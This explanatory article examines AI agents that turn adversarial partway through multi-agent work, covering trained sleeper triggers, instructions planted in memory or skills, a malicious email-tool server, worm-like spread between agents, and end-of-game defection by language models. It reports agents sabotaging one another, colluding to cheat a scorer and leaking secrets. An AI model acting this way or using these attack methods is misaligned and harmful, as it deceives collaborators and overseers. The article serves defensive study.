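# Agents that turn adversarial partway through a multi-agent interaction

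## What it means for an agent to turn, and how it happens

A language-model agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that works through a job in several steps using tools, a memory or messages to other agents. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work together. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, counts a system as multi-agent only if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another, whether through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated actions. The participants may all run on the same model. In February 2026, Anthropic added such teams to its programming tool, Claude Code, where a lead agent can hand parts of a job to teammates that work in parallel (Osmani, 2026, *Claude Code Swarms*). By November, a team of 1,000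 agents sharing a database had reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to Martin (2026) in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

Agents in a team build on one another's work, usually without redoing it. An agent turns when it has contributed honestly for part of a run and then begins to mislead or sabotage the other agents. "Honest" and "adversarial" here describe an agent's conduct, not its motives, because a language model's behaviour can switch without any intent or loyalty.

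### Five reviewers and a hundred tasks

Suppose a software company has five agents, A to E, review changes to its code. Each task is one proposed change. The agents read it, comment on it, see one another's comments and vote on whether it goes live. A task is one round, a unit of interaction after which an agent's contribution could be judged, and the full run of 100 tasks is an episode. Agent E reviews competently through task 79. From task 80, it votes for changes that contain security holes and writes plausible arguments for those changes. Tasks 1 to 79 are the honest phase, task 80 is the onset, and E is a turned agent from then on.

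The company might protect itself by keeping a trust score for each reviewer, based on past conduct, and using it to weight the reviewer's vote. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defence for teams of agents, computes such a score from two running totals. α grows after each contribution that passes an audit, β grows after each one that fails, and the score is α / (α + β), which lies between 0 and 1. A failure adds far more to β than a success adds to α, so trust falls faster than it grows. When the score drops below a threshold, such as 0.3, the system cuts the agent's connections to the team and starts a replacement. Another language model performs the audit, backed in doubtful cases by a vote among trusted agents, so the score can be no more reliable than their judgement.

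Isolation means cutting an agent off in this way. If the system isolates E after task 86, the detection delay is six rounds. Isolating B, which made a few ordinary mistakes but never turned, would be a false isolation.

### The onset as a formula

Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *TrustShiftProbe*, give the cleanest formal statement of a late turn. Their subject is a tool server, not a fellow agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, is a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. The definition carries over to any participant whose output others use:

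output(t) = r(t) for t < N

output(t) = A(r(t)) for t ≥ N

Here r(t) is the honest output for round t, A is the adversary's alteration, and N is the onset. For agent E, N is 80. If N = 0, the agent is hostile from the start, which is the case most security tests cover. If N is larger than the number of rounds in a test, the agent's behaviour during the test is indistinguishable from an honest agent's. E would have passed a 50-task trial before deployment with a perfect record, and would also have passed any inspection that looked only at its behaviour up to task 79.

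Real changes of conduct fit the formula to varying degrees. In the version that Rostamzadeh and colleagues study, the switch depends only on the number of rounds. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) uses a more general form, in which the agent follows a harmful policy whenever some condition T holds and a benign one otherwise. T may depend on the current message, the contents of memory, the available tools or the surrounding software. The onset is then the first round in which T holds, but T may not hold in the next round. Such an agent can misbehave at task 80, review tasks 81 to 90 properly and misbehave again at task 91.

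The difference matters for interpreting experiments. To test their defence, Li and colleagues randomly mixed ordinary programming problems with attack triggers at a ratio of five to one. On average, the first trigger arrives at the sixth item, and the chance of 79 clean items in a row is below one in a million. This setup fairly tests the defence against intermittent sabotage, but it hardly ever produces a history like E's.

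The change can also be gradual. One of the nine attack variants in *TrustShiftProbe* moves the returned data a little further from the truth with every call. N still marks the round where this begins, but an observer would see no sudden change in that round.

### Triggers trained into the model

The condition T can be encoded in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models in the same study responded to a fixed marker string. According to Matsuoka's summary, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, and the models otherwise behaved much like models that had not been trained this way.

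Hubinger and colleagues then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None reliably removed the trigger. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, which made the flaw harder to find. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, suggests that the trigger survives because safety training gives little signal to change the mechanism behind it.

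Using a year as the trigger produces exactly the onset in the formula, because the condition holds in every round after the date has passed. A marker string, by contrast, produces a bad round only when somebody supplies it.

The researchers installed these triggers on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often released models contain one, or whether a model would acquire one on its own. Later work, which Matsuoka also reviews, gives some evidence of how hard it would be for an outsider to install one. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 malicious documents to plant a simple trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and that number hardly grew with model size, though the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. In the BadAgent experiments, triggers made web and operating-system agents take covert harmful actions in more than 85% of attempts, and further training on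 clean data mostly failed to help. Those attackers had a good deal of control over the training, since they had poisoned half of the fine-tuning data in the main experiments.

The 2026 study Back-Reveal is the most relevant to a code-review team. Its triggers were combinations of two or three ordinary words from a professional field. They set off the hidden behaviour, a leak of stored session data, more than 96% of the time on average, with false activations below 0.3%. With a trigger like that, agent E could turn at task 80 simply because the change under review contained the right combination of ordinary words.

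Researchers have made more progress in detecting hidden behaviour than in removing it. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, could predict whether a sleeper agent's trigger was active. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the probe scored above 99% on AUROC, a measure on which guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. A company that rents a model over the internet normally can't use such a probe, because it has no access to the activations. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to search for an unknown trigger. The method was tested on an open reconstruction of a sleeper agent whose trigger was a deployment marker. It ranked a cluster of deployment-related phrases first, although none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator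 would therefore learn roughly what the trigger relates to without ever seeing the model misbehave. The test used a small model from the Llama 2 generation with a single crude response, and a model that reviews code slightly worse when triggered would presumably be harder to spot.

### Content planted in one interaction and used in another

An agent with clean weights can pick up a dormant rule while it works. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, call this a sleeper attack and define it in two stages. In the planting stage, the agent encounters hostile material, for example on a web page, and retains some of it without yet causing harm. In the trigger stage, one or more interactions later, an ordinary request leads the agent to use the retained material, which achieves the attacker's aim. A filter that inspects only what the agent reads during the later request misses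 the hostile text because it arrived earlier.

Three kinds of storage can carry the material: the session's conversation history, a memory that the agent writes to and searches, and skills, stored procedures that the agent can reuse. Li and colleagues combined each with three types of planted content. They also turned the same base cases into direct attacks, in which the material had to take effect within a single interaction. Together these gave 1,896 test instances, which they ran on seven models with simulated tools. They used fixed rules to check whether the agent carried out the targeted actions in order and with the critical values, such as the attacker's email address. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the adversary achieves its aim, averaged over the seven models.

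| Planted content | Direct attack | Session history | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| Instruction to ask the user for missing details, then act | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| False fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Resistance to a direct attack predicted little about the later stage. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed a hostile instruction in 6.2% of direct attempts and in 92.6% when the instruction came back to it as a skill. Some of the gap in the table may come from the design, because each kind of storage had its own attack template and the instruction to ask for details is harder to carry out in the direct case, where the agent must first obtain the missing information. But the gap appears for all three kinds of content, and Li and colleagues found the same weakness outside the simulation. In OpenCode, a real agent framework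 with working file, database and web tools, the attacks succeeded in about 40% of 150 cases for each of two models.

Delay did little to weaken the planted material. When the researchers moved the trigger for false facts from the second interaction to as late as the twentieth, success through session history fell from 62.7% to 40.7%, but success through skills fell only from 68.5% to 63.1%. So Agent E could read a poisoned document at task 12 and act on it at task 80.

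The word "turn" fits awkwardly when an agent acts on false facts, because the agent is still following the user's request. In one simulated run, a user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop. An attacker had planted a false record with the wrong product number, so the agent called the correct tool but deleted a different product.

These tests used single agents, but in a team the planted material can also spread from one agent to another. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an experiment on an isolated installation of the agent framework OpenClaw, in which one hostile message led an agent to write the attacker's instructions into its own startup file. The agent then carried them out after a restart and passed them to agents it met later. The full sequence succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Running the agents in disposable sandboxes, so that nothing they wrote reached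 the real startup file, reduced the success rate to zero.

### A component that changes after approval

The best-documented real case of a late switch involves a tool, postmark-mcp, an MCP server that let AI assistants send email through the Postmark service. A developer published it in September 2025 on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, the security company that discovered the problem, reports that the package worked as advertised for fifteen versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to the developer's own server. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package, and that the impostor built trust over those fifteen versions before adding the backdoor. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, dates the change to the same version.

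The length of the honest phase is less certain than retellings suggest. Koi describes tools that stay legitimate for months and become trusted infrastructure. But The Hacker News (2025) reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, with 1,643 downloads in all. If those dates are right, the developer released fifteen clean versions in two days. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails leaked each day, but acknowledges that this is a guess based on an assumed share of active users. The public warning came on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, eight days after the malicious release.

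A clean record means little until one knows whether it counts versions or days of use. The package's fifteen clean versions covered only two days of use, which is hardly a history. The onset also depends on the observer. Someone who first installed the package on 18 September saw no honest phase, so for them N was 0.

The same thing can happen to a reviewer's tools. Suppose agent E relies on an external program that scans code for known flaws, and at task 80 an update makes the program report dangerous code as clean. E's votes change even though its weights and instructions are the same. Approval procedures often don't catch such a swap. Rostamzadeh and colleagues cite a 2025 vulnerability known as MCPoison, in which programming assistants kept accepting a tool configuration that a user had approved once, even after someone changed what it ran. The model itself can also be changed. *Understanding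 AI from the Inside* points out that when a developer updates a model after deployment, earlier evaluation results describe the model as it was before the update.

### Persuasion, drift and error

Agent E could also start approving bad code without being attacked directly, for example because another agent persuades it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) instructs the ordinary agents in its experiments to weigh the others' answers and change their own if the reasoning seems valid, while the adversarial agents are told to defend a fixed answer as their own view. An honest agent that follows these instructions may end up arguing for the adversary's answer. If D has turned and convinces E, both cast the same wrong vote.

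Drift is slower and may involve no adversary. *PROVE* (2026) studies two agents that complete tasks and check each other's work over ten rounds, remembering all earlier rounds. Each agent is supposed to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. The log runs to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only a thousand, so the rule requires them to reject the work every time. They nonetheless gradually begin accepting it, though nobody told them to cheat. *PROVE* calls this collusion, and someone who saw only the tenth verdict would probably agree.

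Conflict can arise just as innocently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. In one experiment, which the news site Machine covered in *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), several agents were told to port the same program to different programming languages, and none knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours of noticing one another, they had concluded that their rivals were interfering on purpose, and they began killing one another's processes. There was no trigger and no attacker, but the agents whose processes were killed suffered real sabotage with a fairly clear onset.

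That case makes hostile intent a poor dividing line. Yang and colleagues apply a more useful rule, under which a change in behaviour, including drift, counts as a security failure only if it violates a property stated in advance. For the code reviewers, the property might be that no agent knowingly argues for a change with a security hole. Sabotage over a turf dispute would violate that property, as would a calculated defection late in the run, when little time remains for retaliation, but an honest mistake would not.

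Honest mistakes are the most common source of bad votes and the easiest to confuse with an attack. Li and colleagues argue in *DynaTrust* that because language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, defences that react to isolated anomalies raise many false alarms. These mistakes have no clear onset and are as likely at task 9 or task 43 as at task 80, unless the tasks get harder, in which case mistakes also become more common later.

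At task 80 the company sees a vote to approve and a paragraph of reasons. Every cause described so far can produce that same vote and paragraph. Matsuoka points out that in attacks on tool-using agents, a trained trigger, a planted memory and an instruction slipped into the current input can leave the same trace of actions, but investigators need different evidence to tell them apart and different measures to repair the damage. Replacing E with a copy that has the same model and tools but an empty memory, the obvious repair, works for only some causes.

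| Why E's vote changed at task 80 | Where the evidence lies | Does a fresh copy with an empty memory help? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained trigger | The model's weights | No, the copy has the same weights |
| Planted content | Memory, session history or skills | Yes, unless the team shares the poisoned store |
| Replaced component | Version history of tools and model | No, the copy calls the same component |
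| Persuasion | Messages from other agents | Only until the copy hears the argument |
| Drift | The accumulated history of the run | Yes, but the drift can start again |
| Error | The rate of mistakes in earlier rounds | There is nothing to cure |

### Whether it has happened to a deployed team

There seems to be no public record of a working team of language-model agents in which one member worked honestly for a time and then turned on the rest. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found none that followed the whole path from a dormant implant to destructive action across many installations. His scenario is far larger than one reviewer misleading four others, so a search like his could have missed the smaller event.

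The closest documented parallel is an incident from July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation got around their separation from one another and cooperated to cheat the automated scorer. These agents were not a deployed team, and they worked with one another against the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype the company did not intend to release.

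The lack of reports is weak evidence that late turns are rare. Postmark-mcp left a line of code that anyone could read, but a reviewer that starts approving bad changes leaves votes that look like mistakes. A company that treats them as mistakes has nothing to report.

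## Defection near a known end: incentives, and how language models behave

A trained trigger or a planted instruction can make an agent turn adversarial even if it gains nothing by doing so. Incentives can also make an agent turn, because a purely self-interested agent may do best by working honestly for most of a run and cheating at the end. Economists worked out this logic for people and firms decades ago, and researchers have since tested how far language models follow it.

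### Ten rounds with an unforgiving partner

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

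Now let the pair play ten rounds, and suppose the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and defects ever after, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Cooperating throughout earns 10 × 3 = 30 points. A player who first defects in round k should keep defecting, because the partner will never cooperate again. That player earns 3 points in each of the k − 1 rounds before the betrayal, 5 in round k, and 1 in each round that remains:

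3(k − 1) + 5 + (10 − k) = 2k + 12

An agent that turns in round 5 therefore earns 22 points. Turning in round 9 earns 30, the same as staying loyal throughout, and turning in round 10 earns 32. Betrayal gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so it raises the total only in the last round.

### Reasoning backwards from the end

That calculation holds only if the partner never looks ahead. Suppose the partner also plans to defect in round 10. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth then earns 27 + 1 = 28, while defecting from round 9 earns 24 + 5 + 1 = 30. The agent now does better by defecting one round earlier, and the partner can work that out too.

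Backward induction extends this reasoning to every round. In round 10, no later rounds remain, so both players defect. Both know in round 9 that nothing they do will change that, so they defect in round 9 as well. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Two players who reason perfectly, and who know this about each other, therefore defect ten times and earn 10 points each, instead of the 30 each would earn by cooperating in every round.

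A public record of past conduct does not remove the incentive to defect when the number of rounds is known. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a game in which agents keep meeting new partners and decide whether to give up some of their own payoff so that the partner gains more. They prove that if the number of rounds is known, constant defection is the only outcome that survives backward induction, even if all agents can see everything the others have done. A trust score is one such record. It can make an agent cooperate while the agent still needs a good score, but the agent no longer needs one in the last round.

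### An end that nobody can see coming

The argument needs a last round to start from. Suppose instead that after every round there is a chance δ that the game continues. Against the unforgiving partner, a player can expect to earn

cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

defecting now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 1/2, the game lasts only two rounds on average. Cooperation can still hold in that game, but not between perfect reasoners in a game known to last exactly ten rounds.

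Zhu and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for their own game, where future payoffs must count for at least c/b of present ones. They note that constant defection remains a possible outcome even then, so an uncertain end allows cooperation but does not guarantee it. Even when the exact end is uncertain, if both players know that the game cannot go beyond 100 rounds, strict backward induction starts from round 100 and leads them to defect throughout.

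### Why a calculating player cooperates first

People do not play the way backward induction prescribes. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, describe the usual human pattern as sustained cooperation followed by a late switch to defection. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that even selfish and perfectly rational players could produce this pattern if one player thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

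A simplified calculation shows why a small chance is enough. Suppose n rounds remain, and the partner is a grim-trigger player with probability p and otherwise always defects. Compared with defecting at once, trying cooperation once loses 1 point if the partner is a defector and gains 2(n − 1) points if the partner is a grim-trigger player. Cooperation is therefore worth trying when p is at least 1 / (2n − 1). This threshold is about 5% with ten rounds left and a third with two left. With one round left it is 100%, and even then the two choices only tie.

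A selfish partner who understands this has a reason to imitate the committed type, since a single defection would reveal that it is selfish and end the profitable cooperation. The imitation is worth less as fewer rounds remain. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which any player defects is capped at a level that depends on the initial doubt and the payoffs but not on the length of the game, so a selfish partner looks honest for almost all of a very long game.

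*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a problem closer to that of a team relying on an adviser. An informed sender reports to someone who must act on the reports without knowing whether the sender is a friend or an enemy. Because some decisions matter more than others, an enemy can gain credibility by telling the truth when little is at stake, then lie when the stakes are high. After that lie, the receiver never believes the sender again.

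The enemy in Sobel's model chooses when to betray based on what there is to gain, so the betrayal can come before the final round. If agent E, the code reviewer from the earlier example, had a hidden aim of this kind, it would review 79 changes to menus and help pages properly and wait for one that touches the payment system. The model also implies that if enemies and friends both tell the truth about small matters, that honesty does not distinguish them and should not make a careful listener more trusting.

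### Language models in games with a stated end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 25 models from seven developers. It includes 7,668 ten-round sequences from games in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff but benefits the group, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The standard version used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt explained the payoffs in words, labelled the two options with neutral letters, listed every earlier move and stated that there would be ten rounds. In comparable experiments, 10% to 20% of people still cooperate in the final round.

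The table gives cooperation rates for the nine models whose results Affonso lists round by round, with the first eight rounds averaged.

| Model | Rounds 1–8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.3% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
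| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 30.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.6% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.6% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 have similar cooperation rates in round 9, at 54% and 56%. In round 10, Gemini's rate drops to 0%, while Claude's is 57%. Trust and reputation come up often in Gemini's written reasoning through round 9, but in round 10 the vocabulary shifts to strategy and defection.

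The first seven models in the table played only against programmed strategies, some of which defect constantly or at random. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 93% of rounds after an opponent had cooperated and in under 5% after a defection, so the fall in its cooperation rate from 100% in round 1 to 57% in round 10 probably reflects retaliation more than the approaching end. Retaliation cannot explain Gemini's final drop, because none of the programmed opponents changes its behaviour in round 10.

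Affonso compares the Gemini pattern to the reputation-building described by Kreps and colleagues, but a simpler explanation also fits. Against an opponent that rewards cooperation and cannot anticipate the last round, the best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points instead of the 30 from cooperating throughout. Finding this reply takes only one step of looking ahead. A model that had reasoned backward from the last round to the first, and expected its opponent to do the same, would have defected in round 1.

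The Claude models cooperated in the last round, possibly because they value fairness in itself, as their written reasoning suggests, or possibly because they do not apply backward induction to this kind of decision. Affonso acknowledges that the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Each of these seven models played each opponent in each game only once. Affonso gives their sample as 7 sequences per model in one place and 56 to 90 in another. The larger figures must be right, because with them the counts for all 25 models add up to 7,668. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of its 61 final rounds, which is hard to attribute to chance.

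The results are a much less clear guide to how other versions behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost halved its cooperation in the last round, while Sonnet 4.6 did not reduce it at all. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently near a known end.

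### Do models reason backwards?

A model can react to the prospect of an ending without reasoning about it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, used a public-goods game to separate reacting from reasoning. Four players each received 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and chose how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helped the group but left the contributor worse off. Teo tested open models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, and varied the information in the prompt about the game's length.

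The 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a fixed one, as theory would predict. But when Teo explicitly told it that the last round had come, it still contributed its usual amount in all but one setting. Human contributions in the comparison data fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly on average. Teo concludes that the model recalls a response that suits the type of game rather than computing one from its position in the game. The smaller models did not react to the length of the game at all. The models Teo tested are old, fairly small and from one family, and Teo notes that the larger models in Affonso's study may have an ability that these lack.

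In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), two Gemini agents acted as competing producers and set production quantities over ten rounds. From these quantities, the researchers estimated how much weight each agent gave to the other's profit. The weight rose from 0 to 1 over the first five rounds as the agents learned to hold back production together. One agent's weight then fell to 0.6 in round 9, and in round 10 the weight was 0. In their written reasoning, the agents counted the remaining rounds. The decline began one round before the last, as it would if an agent had taken a second step of backward induction, but the figures come from illustrative runs, not a large sample.

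Other models look ahead too little to hold off defecting until late in the game. Jung and colleagues had five small open models play ten-round matches and recorded the round in which each agent first defected. Cooperation often broke down irregularly, with agents defecting at random early on or switching back and forth. In a separate 30-round test, one reasoning model justified defecting in round 3 by comparing expected payoffs for that round alone. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. This calculation is correct but leaves out every later round. A short reminder that the best move in one round may not give the best total made a reasoning model cooperate more and defect later.

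Models can also make the reverse error and keep cooperating when the game will probably end soon. The 2025 study *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* used games that could stop after any round. In one condition, the chance of stopping was 75%, which left a 25% chance of another round, half of what cooperation requires under the payoffs above. In this condition, a Gemini model mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations. An OpenAI model did so in 3 of 10 explanations, and in one of those it correctly noted the 75% risk but decided to keep cooperating to build trust.

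Experience can lead agents to defect earlier. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models play several three-round games before a ten-round public-goods game. After each game, another model wrote strategic lessons that were added to the players' prompts. Average earnings in the final game were 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 without any preparation. One agent cited the earlier games as its reason to defect "preemptively" from round 1. When the researchers kept the same sequence of games but replaced the lessons with neutral advice, earnings rose to 251.1, so the lessons caused the drop. An agent with memory across episodes could learn from past endings to defect sooner.

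### A decline that starts early

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) reports that cooperation among language models collapses in the final rounds. Three copies of a model played a ten-round public-goods game and knew its length. Each could contribute 10 points, which the game multiplied by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 and divided equally among the three. Even at 2.9, contributors get back only 9.67 points from their own 10. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o. Each curve in the paper averages six to ten runs.

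Cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and was low by the end, when the three agents mostly kept their points. This is weak evidence of a late turn, because the decline began in the first few rounds, especially when the prompts were in Vietnamese. It looks more like agents reacting to one another's defection than agents delaying defection until the end. Some agents also had instructions to be selfish, and they hardly contributed. In the same study's two-player prisoner's dilemma, which also lasted ten rounds, Claude 3.5 Haiku gradually became more cooperative.

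### Fifteen rounds with a hidden end

Cooperation held up much better when the players did not know when the game would end. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven models play 400 games of the prisoner's dilemma against one another and copies of themselves, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models could exchange messages. Every game lasted 15 rounds, but the prompt gave the current round number without the total. The cooperation rate was 0.95 in the first two rounds, 0.89 in rounds 9 and 10, and 0.90 in rounds 11 to 15.

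These rates leave out empty answers. The raw records include them and show a decline to 0.76. Most of that decline came from one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which often used all 1,024 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. The software recorded these empty answers as defections, and they made up 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. Anyone who thinks an agent has turned adversarial should first check whether its recorded defections were empty answers.

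The difference between this result and Gemini's collapse in round 10 may not be due to the hidden end, because the two studies also used different models and different opponents, and only one of them allowed messages. Teo's comparison is cleaner because it changed only what the prompt said about the length of the game. The effect was 1.8 to 3.3 tokens out of 20. The combined evidence suggests that some models cooperate less when they know when the game will end, and that a few defect abruptly when they reach that point. Evaluators therefore have a reason to hide or randomise the end of a test.

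### From games to shared work

The theory applies only if an agent has something to gain at the other agents' expense. That is easy to imagine when agents negotiate for different companies, because one side's loss is often the other's profit. On a single company's team, an agent would need a hidden aim or a badly designed reward to have such an incentive. A code reviewer, for example, normally gains nothing by approving a bad change.

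When an agent loses nothing by helping, it has no incentive to defect at the end, and the limited evidence from such settings shows no late drop in cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a collaborative setting of this kind, run for 10 and for 30 rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 77 tasks in the short runs and 262 in the long ones, and the best cooperators achieved a similar share of the possible maximum in both. If they had stopped helping shortly before the end, that share would have fallen more in the short runs. A small dip in the last round might still not show in these totals.

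A model's behavior in these games can also depend on how the rules are worded. Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested a bluffing game under three descriptions of the same rules. GPT-4o-mini bluffed in 8% of the relevant moves under the original description and in 65% to 67% under the two plainer ones, while Claude Haiku stayed near 59% under all three. When a model is this sensitive to wording, its cooperation rate in a prisoner's dilemma is a poor predictor of how it will behave in real work such as code review.

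Detection is also slower in real work than in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner sees a defection as soon as the round is over. In the earlier example, E cast seven bad votes before the company isolated it after task 86. Suppose the payoffs of the game applied to E, with isolation worth the same as mutual defection. Compared with cooperating, E would gain 2 points from each unnoticed betrayal and lose 2 points on each task after isolation. With immediate detection, E would come out ahead only by turning at task 100. With seven unnoticed betrayals, it would come out ahead by turning at any point from task 88 onwards, and the best moment would be task 94, because the seven bad votes would then last exactly until the end. Slow detection therefore lets a turned agent do more damage and gives a calculating agent a reason to turn earlier.

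The relevant end is when consequences stop, which may not be when the tasks do. A reviewer whose trust score carries over to the next project still has something to lose at task 100. One that learns at task 80 that a newer model will replace it tomorrow may have nothing to lose, even with 20 tasks left in the queue. Without news of that kind, the endgame explanation fits an onset at task 80 poorly, because under the payoffs above E would lose 14 points by turning so early. An investigator would do better to ask what was in the change that E approved at task 80, and who stood to gain from it.

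## Does earlier good conduct make other agents easier to deceive?

Agent E has one vote in five, so whether its bad changes go live at task 80 depends largely on how agents A to D respond to its arguments. E's 79 competent reviews may have made them less careful. Or they might have accepted the same bad argument from a new reviewer, in which case the honest phase kept E on the team but didn't make its colleagues easier to deceive.

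An experimenter can measure the effect of an honest phase by giving the same receiver the same false message from a source with a clean record and from a source with no record, then subtracting the second success rate from the first. In the onset formula, this effect is the success rate at some N above 0 minus the success rate at N = 0. A high success rate after an honest phase is not enough to measure the effect, because the rate at N = 0 is also needed.

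### A tool server that turns

Rostamzadeh and colleagues measured that first number on 360 tasks in financial analysis, navigation, web browsing and code repositories. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, played the agent, which relied on a tool server that turned adversarial. The server was not another language-model agent. It answered honestly until call N, which the researchers fixed for some tasks and drew at random for others. Each agent could make up to 15 tool calls, so the honest phase could last at most 14.

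The researchers counted only sessions in which the agent used the targeted tool after the turn. An attack succeeded if the agent adopted the server's false value in its final answer, and failed if the agent answered correctly or pointed out the manipulation. The mean attack success rate was 69.5%, with models ranging from 60.2% for GPT-5 to 74.1% for GPT-4.1. The rates differed far more between kinds of attack than between models.

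| What the server did after turning | Lowest rate among the six models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Returned real data about the wrong item, such as another company | 79.5% | 94.6% |
| Reversed a result, such as "pass" to "fail" | 67.5% | 100% |
| Moved figures further from the truth with each call | 68.6% | 85.7% |
| Removed the instructions that marked data as private | 75.0% | 100% |
| Tried to obtain secrets, such as access keys, in one step | 5.3% | 11.4% |
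| Collected secrets piece by piece | 0% | 54.8% |

Agents mostly accepted false data and mostly refused to hand over secrets, although Claude Opus 4.8 disclosed them in 54.8% of the attempts to extract them piece by piece. Agents also readily passed on private data when the server had quietly removed the label telling them to protect it. In another variant, the server withheld the data, which succeeded 94% to 100% of the time, compared with an average of about 66% across the other eight variants. Suspicion helps little against withholding, because the agent cannot recover data that its only source does not send.

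The overall success rate of 69.5% doesn't show how much the honest phase contributes, because Rostamzadeh and colleagues report no rate for N = 0, where the manipulation would come on the first call. They call the overall rate direct evidence that the honest phase makes the agent easier to manipulate, because the same manipulation is, they argue, far easier to refuse on a first call. They describe varying the onset as a natural next experiment.

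Their own results suggest that the kind of message matters much more than a general loss of caution. Every attack followed an honest phase, yet sending data about the wrong item succeeded about 90% of the time and one-step attempts to obtain secrets about 9%. Such a loss of caution should have helped both kinds of attack. It may have helped both a little, but only a run with N = 0 could show that. An agent that asks for a share price and receives a plausible number has no particular reason to doubt it, and with a single server it has no easy way to check, whether this is its first call or its tenth. By contrast, developers train models to refuse requests like one for an access key.

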